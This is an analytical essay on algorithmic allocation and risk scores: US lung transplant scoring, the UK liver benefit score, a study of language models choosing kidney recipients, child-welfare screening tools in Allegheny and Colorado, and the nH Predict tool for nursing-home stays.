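In a personal comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, writes that transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the launch and that the simulations had underestimated the effect. Sinha says the rates improved after the OPTN rescaled the blood-type points in September 2023 so that type O earned the full 5.

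Ruth's scores show how much the rescaling matters. Her blood type and her height each rule out half of all donors, but she gets 4.72 points for blood type and 0.43 for height. Some difference is reasonable, because other patients compete for type O lungs. Still, the shortest patients consistently get fewer transplants, according to committee minutes published by OPTN (2025). A registry representative told the committee that this disproportionately affects women, and that the disadvantages of height and blood type multiply when a patient has both. If the two are independent, Ruth can use only a quarter of donors, but a weighted sum just adds the points for each disadvantage and gives nothing extra for the combination.

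### Deaths on the waiting list since 2023

Before the launch, Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of the score on patients who were waiting in 2018 and 2019. They forecast 36% to 47% fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to Physician's Weekly, with the largest drops in the versions that gave efficiency the least weight.

The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early national and multicentre analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths among waiting patients. A conference abstract covered in ConsultantLive's *Lung transplant waitlist outcomes improved after 2023 allocation system change* also reported an improvement among the most critically ill.

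It is less clear how much of this is due to the score. Such studies typically compare patients before and after March 2023, and organ donation has been rising for over a decade, so some improvement would probably have come anyway. The later group in *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist* runs from March 2023 to September 2024, so it includes patients from before and after the blood-type correction. An HRSA representative told the lung committee in 2025 that nobody could credit the gains to the score alone. But a simulation had predicted fewer deaths in advance, which makes it more likely that the score contributed.

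### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

The United Kingdom handles the conflict differently for livers. Since 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the health service body that allocates organs, has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the estimated time a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus the estimated time without a transplant. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

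This calculation needs no weights, because both quantities are in days of life, but the five-year limit is a value judgement. Suppose Maya, aged 30, can expect to live 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant and 3 without, while Frank, aged 62, can expect 4.3 with and 2 without. Frank ranks first, because his benefit is 2.3 years and Maya's is 1.5. If Maya could expect 30 years in total with a transplant and 4 without, and Frank 12 with and 2.5 without, her lifetime gain would be 26 years and his 9.5, so she would rank first without the limit.

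The score counts survival only up to five years. Most patients who receive a liver live for most of that time, so their expected survival with a transplant differs little. The ranking then depends largely on how long they would live without one. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their score, and the decades they might gain beyond the five years are not counted.

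The Financial Times investigated the scheme in 2023 and reported that patients aged 26 to 39 were waiting months longer than those over 60, although the two groups had waited about equally long before the score was introduced. The same year, Attia and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that the models produced implausible results for patients with liver cancer, whose scores could fall because of the cancer. Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the five-year limit was a technical choice that affected who lives, and that patients had little chance to notice it.

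The health service defends the scheme by pointing to overall results. In 2024 Allen and colleagues, some of them at NHS Blood and Transplant, reported in the *Journal of Hepatology* that fewer patients died waiting under the scheme and that survival after transplant had not worsened. These results are a strong argument for the scheme over its predecessor, but they do not answer the complaint about age, since deaths can fall overall while one group waits longer. A longer limit would help younger patients, but a model can predict 20-year survival only from people who had their transplants more than 20 years ago, when treatment was different.

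The US lung score also counts only the first five years of survival after a transplant. The effect is weaker there because urgency and survival earn separate points and children get a large bonus, but a 30-year-old still gets no credit for the years after the fifth.

### Offers that skip patients on the list

A ranking only matters if people follow it. When lungs become available, the procurement organisation must offer them to patients in order of score. In *allocation out of sequence*, the organisation skips some of those patients.

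HRSA told the lung committee in November 2025 that one in five organs of all kinds had bypassed patients on the waiting list in the previous year, as had about 15% of lungs in 2024. About 90% of patients on the list had been skipped, which is possible because a single organ can bypass many people. Being skipped does not always harm a patient, since some of these patients' surgeons would have declined the organ. One committee member asked whether skipping raises a patient's risk of death, and the minutes contain no data in reply.

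Procurement organisations have a reason to skip patients on the list, because organs deteriorate while hospitals consider offers. A committee member said each hospital has an hour to answer the initial offer and then half an hour for each further patient, so working through the top 20 could take 11 hours. KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026) reported that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. Another committee member thought some out-of-sequence offers were necessary to avoid waste.

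HRSA suspected that the lung score had lowered compliance. The score shared lungs more widely, which put more hospitals near the top of each list. HRSA said compliance had dropped most in the Northeast and Midwest, where allocation had changed most. That regional pattern is better evidence than the national rise in noncompliance alone. Committee members replied that HRSA's own graphs showed compliance dipping after policy changes for every organ, and that compliance for lungs was already recovering without any new policy. At a meeting four days earlier, contractor staff had confirmed that noncompliance fell in September (OPTN, 2025).

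The committee considered three ways to give nearby patients more priority. In the simulations, the version the OPTN later adopted cut the median travel distance by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Transplant rates for children and short patients fell slightly. Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. When the vice chair asked which version they would choose if the board insisted on acting, nine chose the version with a 15% weight and three abstained.

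Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt that version by emergency action. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score, and out-of-sequence lung offers were approaching their pre-2023 level. Board members worried that the improvement would not last once people stopped watching. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 and expire after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently.

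The remedy seems poorly matched to the problem. If each additional patient adds half an hour, a list of 25 patients takes about as long with 14 hospitals on it as with 16. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct lung transplantation at Tampa General Hospital, pointed out in the public comments that hospitals unwilling to fly far can already filter out distant offers. Sinha suggested ordering offers partly by how likely each hospital is to accept, which would address the delay directly. He also said the change could hardly have been an emergency, since it took almost six months to implement.

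### Who answers for a lung

The committee and the board answer for the weights. Because the OPTN publishes the formula, Sinha could object to the loss of 0.28 points for blood type O, and the Lung Transplant Foundation could object that the board had acted without asking the public first. The foundation had helped nearly 350 people submit comments before the consultation closed in July 2026, and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also protested. But the foundation notes that the board will review these comments itself before it votes again. In Bovens's terms, the board is therefore both the actor and the forum. HRSA could be a separate forum, but it had pressed for the change.

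The transplant surgeon answers for accepting or declining an offer. The rules let surgeons override the ranking by declining, and this has large effects. A study described by Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, found a 16-fold difference between US centres in how quickly a patient gets a kidney. Some surgeons have more experience with difficult organs, but Husain also blames the way regulators grade hospitals, which has made some reluctant to use imperfect organs.

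Patients may not know about these refusals. Katherine Screws of Phoenix waited three years for an intestine that her hospital had expected within about six months. A procurement organisation then showed her how hospitals differed in what they accepted. She joined another hospital's list and had a transplant within weeks. The registry now publishes each centre's waiting times and outcomes in a form meant for patients. Patients can use this information to choose a centre, but not to question a particular refusal.

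The procurement organisation answers for skipping patients, and the rules do not let it do so at will. An OPTN contractor reviews the lists behind completed transplants and investigates possible violations. In November 2025 HRSA also planned a public scorecard of each organisation's out-of-sequence offers. LifeLink of Florida, one of these organisations, told the OPTN in July 2026 that the integrity of the system depends on a commitment shared with hospitals and regulators. That is true, but sharing responsibility also makes it harder to hold any one of them accountable.

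Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) describes a federal rule of 3 November 2026 that keeps performance-based certification for the 55 organ procurement organisations and should open 35 service areas to competition. Certification depends partly on the number of organs transplanted, which the organisations say they cannot control because surgeons decide whether to accept an organ. This measure may also reward skipping patients, since an organ offered quickly to the fortieth patient can be transplanted and counted before it spoils waiting for the first 39 to decide.

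### Language models and kidney patients

The OPTN spent years on simulation and debate to decide how much weight to give blood type relative to a year of life. A language model can choose between two patients in seconds, without anyone having defined the criteria. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of nine models with those people made in earlier experiments. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

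The researchers first asked the models to choose between patients in 14 pairs, running the full series 60 times with each model. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally agreed with most people in choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models with reported figures.

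A further experiment tested how the models weighed criteria against each other. In it, 289 people each compared eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs, and each model did the same 30 times. Each patient was young or old, drank lightly or heavily, and was in good health or in remission from cancer. People generally put age ahead of drinking but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In effect, these models gave one criterion absolute priority and used the others only to break ties.

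Dickerson and colleagues treat this rigidity as a departure from human judgement, and in these data it is. But people do not always reason with weighted sums. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite interviews in which many people described using rules with thresholds. Majority agreement is also a weak test of whether a criterion belongs in the decision. The US lung score gives no points for dependents or sobriety, even if those criteria are popular.

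In another set of pairs, when one patient was better on every criterion, nearly all of the 150 people chose the same patient, and so did the models. When the criteria conflicted and people were divided, most models often sided against the human majority. They gave more weight to expected years gained and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time already spent waiting.

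The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the pairs. The models rarely used it, though Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing a single model asked 60 times with a population of people who have different values. They argue that an organisation would probably put the same questions to one model over and over, which seems right. A patient whom most people would pass over would still win sometimes if many human panels made the decisions, but would lose almost every time if one model did. The lung score is at least as rigid, since Carl beats Ruth every time, but Ruth can find out that distance was the reason and ask the OPTN to justify using it.

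Finally, the researchers trained four smaller models on real human choices, using 30 decisions from each of 132 people for training and another ten from each for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of the test choices before training and 77% after, about as many as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When people could also choose to flip a coin, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 45% to 66%.

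After training, the models did express indecision by flipping a coin, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A hospital therefore could not rely on such a model's coin flips to identify the cases that need a committee.

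## Screening child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect. Staff have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and they cannot visit every family. If they dismiss a call about a child who is in danger, the child may suffer further abuse or die. Investigating without good cause can traumatize a family, because officials come to the home and question parents and children about abuse that never happened. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites an estimate that about 37% of American children are the subject of an investigation before adulthood.

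Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive score when screening child-welfare calls since August 2016. The county gave outside researchers its data, and a software fault let them see what staff did when the score was wrong.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) links records from several public services. For everyone named in a call, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses hundreds of items on demographics, earlier child-welfare reports, adult and juvenile criminal justice, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. The first version also used records of public benefits. The second version, introduced in late 2018, dropped these and added birth records.

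The first version combined two models, trained on calls from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if staff dismissed the call. The other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if staff investigated. Each model scored the child from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of children at each score. For each call, staff saw a single score, the highest that any child received from either model.

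Aggregating scores by taking the highest number raises the scores of larger families. If the scores were independent, the chance of getting 15 or more from at least one model would be 51% for one child and 76% for a family with two children. The real effect is smaller because scores within a family tend to be correlated. The rule is defensible, since an investigator visits the whole household and more children means more chances that one is in danger. But staff could easily mistake the number for the risk to the child the call was about.

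Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. The tool can affect what happens to the others, which the county may dismiss. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed how staff handle these reports. A caseworker gathers information, recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report with the score and makes the final decision. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or higher, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", though staff can dismiss it with a supervisor's approval.

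### Predicting removal from home

Nobody has a complete record of which children suffered harm, so the designers had to predict something that agencies do record. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the outcome as a safety problem so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years. Two Allegheny County DHS web pages are less exact. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm within two years", while the other page calls it the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare.

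The training data uses removal from the home to label risk, so it counts a maltreated child whom nobody protects as low-risk and a child whom a court removes by mistake as high-risk. If officials have been quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, the model will learn to give those families higher scores. Still, removal is not an arbitrary outcome to predict. Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in Colorado against hospital records that its developers had never seen, and children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

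The threshold for investigation also determines how missed removals are weighed against needless investigations. In the Colorado tool, a score of 15 corresponds to a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 to a 48% chance. The formula p = c/(c + m) relates the threshold probability p to the harm of a needless investigation, c, and the harm of a missed removal, m. By this formula, a county that investigated every child scoring 15 or more would be treating a missed removal as about six times as bad as a needless investigation, while one that investigated only children scoring 20 would be treating the two errors as about equally bad.

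Allegheny has no such automatic cut-off, but a caseworker needs a supervisor's consent to go against a very high score. No similar rule makes it harder to investigate a family with a very low score. The difference seems to reflect a judgement that missing a child in danger is worse than investigating a family unnecessarily.

Even an accurate probability doesn't show whether an investigation would help. A child may score 20 because the agency has visited the family repeatedly, and one more visit may achieve little. Another child may score low because the family has no history with the agency, even though the caller has just seen a serious injury.

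### What staff did with wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about families, so the tool had shown staff some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They compared the inputs the tool had used at the time with inputs recalculated later to determine both the score staff saw and the one they should have seen. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

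The data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 on which staff had discretion. Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but they changed which ones. They investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label after the launch, up from 58% before. The score clearly influenced staff, but they often departed from it. They dismissed 34% of the calls that carried the label, each time with a supervisor's approval.

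Staff also departed from the displayed score more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls shown as mandatory, but 57% of those shown as mandatory by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only around 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have been labeled mandatory about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. After the investigations, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

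Staff were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated overestimated calls about as often as correctly scored ones. The 57% rate for calls that wrongly received the label was also above the overall rate of 45%, but this doesn't prove automation bias, because the correct score for such a call may still have been as high as 17.

Caseworkers could avoid following a wrong score without spotting the software fault, because they could read the family's records themselves. If they formed a view before running the tool, as Cheng and colleagues later observed, a wrong score came too late to affect their recommendation. The recalculated scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the adults linked to a call can change as a case develops and an investigation may itself add information. These changes could raise the recalculated scores of families whom staff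 had already chosen to investigate, making staff appear skilled at catching underestimates. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros, which is plausible given how large the differences are.

A "correct" score here is only the score the model would have produced from the right inputs. The experiment shows that staff partly made up for a calculation error. It provides little evidence about whether they can tell when a correctly calculated score is wrong about a child.

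### Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues first reported that if the county relied on the tool alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, the gap between Black and white children would be 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in staff decisions. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table uses the corrected figures. Its last row shows a stricter rule, where the county would investigate only calls labelled mandatory.

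| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The tool's gap is larger at least partly because of which families it selects, not just how many. A cut-off of 15 would mean investigating many more families, covering 58% of all the children, but the stricter rule would cover only 26% and still leave a gap of 11.7 points.

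The title of the original study could mislead, however. Staff decisions produced a smaller disparity than full automation would have, but the county has never automated the decision. The actual gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller gap is not always better, because children in one group may need more help.

Interviews and observation suggest that staff arrived at different decisions by looking at the whole report and discounting facts that seemed irrelevant to the allegation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the family's present situation. If Black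 parents are more likely to have such old records, ignoring those records would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race.

The researchers also tried to compare the accuracy of the tool and the staff, but correcting the data reversed the result. The tool had seemed right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%, but the corrected figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. An investigation can change whether a child is later removed, and staff were not trying to predict removal.

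### A randomised trial in Colorado

Testing whether such a tool makes children safer requires a comparison group and a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills had both in their trial of 4,681 children, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the design of Allegheny's tool, also led the team that developed the Colorado one. The Colorado tool predicted a child's removal from home within two years, mainly from the family's history with child welfare, and did not use the current allegation.

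Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new calls. The software randomly chose which households would have their scores available, and a household kept its status if somebody reported it again. Teams didn't have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the discussions where they could see it. They investigated about 30% of calls whether or not the score was available.

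The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer injury admissions, a drop of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166 (p = 0.068, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 43% fewer to 2% more). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). All six measures were lower, though none was statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. The tool probably helped, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

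The teams seem to have got this result by choosing better among children with similar scores. They didn't get it by investigating high-scoring children more often. When teams used the tool, children whose calls they dismissed came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Teams with a score also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time slightly more often in their notes. Perhaps the score saved them the work of summarising a long history and left them more attention for what was new in the call.

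Among children with a score of 20 whose calls the teams dismissed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above with it. A county that already shows staff the score would therefore gain little by requiring them to investigate all such children.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would happen if the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores and ignored its staff's judgment. Staff using the tool still did slightly better, even on assumptions that favoured the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They write in their abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, which is a stronger claim than this estimate supports.

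The trial's results on race are weaker still. Without the tool, low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were about equal. However, the sample had only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities across several groups, but the researchers later traced that result to a software error.

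The trial is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who designed the Allegheny tool together. Their involvement is a reason for caution, but the random assignment and outside hospital records make the result harder to bias.

### Objections and the county's defence

Critics object to what the tool counts as risk. An American Civil Liberties Union analysis, summarised in *Incident 502* in a database of AI incidents, found that the tool gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the law professor Robyn Powell argues that federal disability law forbids public bodies from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. Putnam-Hornstein replies that she knows of no child-welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that leaves out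 parents' mental health and substance use.

Both can be right, since a fact may help predict removal even if the law forbids an agency to use it. The tool could also penalise parents for seeking public help, because treatment through a county service leaves a record with the county, while treatment from a private therapist may not.

The same article reports the case of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose seven-month-old daughter the county took into custody in 2021 after doctors had treated her for dehydration. Andrew had lasting damage from a stroke, and Lauren had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. According to their lawyer, a caseworker told them that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". If so, the caseworker was citing the score well outside the decision it was designed for, which is whether to investigate. The Hackneys could contest custody in family court, but parents cannot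 ask anyone to justify a score they don't know, and an ACLU attorney said she knew of no agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score.

The county's defence is partly procedural. It chose the designers by open competition, commissioned an ethical review and paid for independent evaluations. It also reports holding community meetings, six of them specifically about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds this consultation thin. The county's process evaluation names outside stakeholders including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but has no separate entry for parents the county had investigated. Presenters at the meetings explained that the tool used only data the county already owned, which doesn't answer whether the county should use those data for this purpose.

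The ethical reviewers approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. According to Cheng and colleagues, the county's own later impact evaluation found that accuracy improved for children whom staff investigated but may have fallen slightly for those whose calls they dismissed.

The county also stresses that the score supports professional judgement and does not replace it, and the research supports this claim. That is a good answer to the concern that a computer decides which families to investigate, but a weaker one to complaints about the predicted outcome or the disability data, because the score still changes which families staff investigate.

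Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in late 2022, according to an Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023). Two sources said that US Justice Department lawyers had urged them to file. The Hackneys' lawyer says the department opened an investigation in February 2023, but the department declined to comment. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the inquiry remained open with no public findings. The source is an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools, so its account calls for some caution. It also quotes a federal notice offering $6 million to agencies that pilot predictive analytics in child welfare. In October 2026 the county's website still described the Allegheny tool as in use.

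### When people correct a score

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff coped with the wrong scores. Staff had heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to screen calls before any score existed. Finally, they could override the score, though they needed a supervisor's approval if it was very high.

The Colorado trial fits this account. Its tool left out the current allegation, so the team always had important information that the model lacked. Before the trial, staff practised on examples in which the score alone would mislead them. In one, a child had no history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires staff to investigate. In another, a child had a long history, but the new complaint did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

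The evidence that more time helps is weaker. The benefits in Colorado were concentrated in calls that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but teams talk longer about hard cases, so the extra time may not have caused the benefits. Staff in both counties also had the authority to disagree with the score without losing their jobs over it. People whose managers set targets for matching a prediction have much less freedom to disagree.

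Workers' experience may also matter. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* leaves open whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, reports that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The less experienced workers may simply have been using a helpful tool. But if they rely on the score instead of learning to read a file, the county could lose its protection against faulty scores as experienced staff leave.

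Frequent disagreement with the risk score is not evidence of good judgement. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away by saying it relied too much on history or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. Those criticisms are often fair, but a worker can make them just as easily when the score is right.

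None of these studies removed the records, the time or the freedom to disagree one at a time, so they don't show which of them staff needed most. Laboratory experiments can vary these conditions separately, though with less at stake. Errors in the records themselves are a harder problem. In Allegheny the files were right and the software misread them, so a careful caseworker could do better than the software by opening the file. But if a hostile neighbour has reported a family five times without cause, the file contains the same five reports that raised the score, and reading it may not reveal the problem.

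## Predicting nursing-home stays for US health insurers

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could depart from a score without losing their jobs, but former employees of naviHealth, a company that manages patients' recovery for US health insurers, say they could be fired for departing from a predicted nursing-home stay.

Medicare is the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. After a three-day hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home if the patient needs skilled care. Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same services, but they save money when patients leave sooner.

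If an insurer stops paying for a nursing home too early, a patient who can't reach the toilet alone must go home or pay the bill. If it stops too late, it pays for care the patient no longer needs, in a place where infections spread more easily than at home. Unneeded care is a real problem, since nursing homes made money for decades by keeping patients as long as possible.

### What nH Predict estimates

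NaviHealth predicts nursing-home stays with a tool called nH Predict. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces four investigative articles about it from 2023 by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other illnesses, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software searches a database of about six million earlier patients for similar people. Within minutes, it estimates how many days the patient will stay and how many hours of therapy they will need, and sets a target discharge date.

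According to Ross and Herman, the estimate is based on an average. Suppose ten similar patients had stayed 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 26 and 33 days. The average is 17 days, but an insurer that stopped paying for everyone after day 17 would cut off four of the ten, one of them 16 days early.

The database also records how long people stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that stays depend on patients' family support, their homes and whether they can afford to pay. NaviHealth says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If an insurer ended some of their stays early, the model will have learned to predict shorter stays. NaviHealth has not disclosed exactly where the data come from, and it could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed test of the tool's accuracy.

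### Frances Walter

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The nH Predict tool estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. NaviHealth's reviewers repeatedly referred to the tool's predictions when assessing whether she still qualified for care. Two days before her coverage was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

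On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. It concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Her medical notes from that month recorded pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

Walter stayed and appealed. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. She died in December 2022.

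A physician, the medical director, took part in this decision, so software alone did not end the payments. But the director treated an estimate of how long similar patients stay as evidence of how well Walter had recovered. Walter's notes were better evidence, and they suggested a poorer recovery. This looks like automation bias, though a single case can't rule out that the director had other reasons.

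UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Walter's case happened before then, so it can't be evidence of anything UnitedHealth did after the purchase.

### Staying within 3%, then 1%

Former employees told Ross and Herman that the tool was useful for understanding a patient's likely needs, and that the problem was how managers used it after the acquisition. Internal documents from 2022 gave case managers a goal of keeping stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. The goal for 2023 was less than 1%.

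The target applied to the combined stays of all a case manager's patients. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay at most 101 days. A manager could in principle give one patient a long extension if others left early. Under the 2023 goal, the total included patients who soon went back to hospital, and their shorter stays could help a manager meet the goal.

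The 1% target leaves little room. One case manager had 27 patients. If each were projected to stay 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is under five days. If one patient stayed an extra week, the case manager would miss the target unless another patient left early.

Accurate predictions would not solve this. Suppose stays average exactly 17 days and vary as they do among the ten patients above, and a case manager lets each of 500 patients stay precisely as long as necessary. By chance alone, the combined stay would exceed the projection by more than 3% about 6% of the time, and by more than 1% about 30% of the time. To reliably meet the tighter 1% target, the manager would have to send some patients home before they were ready.

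Formally, case managers had no power to deny care. They assembled the records, ran the tool, and either pressed for more days or recommended a denial to one of naviHealth's physicians, who made the final decision. The target didn't change this arrangement, but it meant that case managers had to consider whether there were any days left to give, as well as whether the patient still needed skilled care. If a case manager didn't ask for more days, the physician might see only a file prepared for a denial.

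The physicians were not always a reliable check either. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, including for patients on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". According to a training document, if a nursing home said that a patient could not safely leave, case managers were to explain that the projection came from similar patients across the country, and then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

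Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including its length-of-stay goal. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so the length-of-stay goal was not the only reason.

The target also makes the most obvious test of the tool, comparing predicted stays with actual ones, unreliable. If staff try to end each stay on the predicted day, the two will agree whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

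### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies using the tool, or rewarding employees for using it, to deny care. It told STAT that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth called nH Predict a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan for a patient's needs, and its spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only". A spokesperson also said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into why a case manager missed the target but would not apply it to an individual patient.

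Some of this is consistent with the documents, which list other measures and calculate the target across patients. But the 1% figure also appeared in a document setting out a single case manager's goals. A physician signs every denial, but that doesn't show how much the prediction influenced it. The same problem arises in law when a lender relies on a credit score that someone else calculated.

The evidence against UnitedHealth is also limited. The November 2023 article on the targets drew on internal documents and three former employees, two of them anonymous. The employees can describe the pressure they felt, but not how often it changed decisions about the millions of people whose care naviHealth managed. Performance records for the whole workforce would be much more informative.

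### The "90% error rate"

Many accounts of nH Predict repeat that it is wrong 90% of the time. The figure comes from a lawsuit that patients and their families brought against UnitedHealth in November 2023. The current complaint, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), alleges that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate". It bases this figure on the claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed through an internal appeal or by a federal judge. It makes that claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the claim and says that it appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

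Even if the 90% reversal rate is accurate, it applies only to denials that somebody appealed. The complaint says that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would mean appeals reverse at most about 0.2% of all denials. The 0.2% appeal rate isn't reliable either, because it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare.

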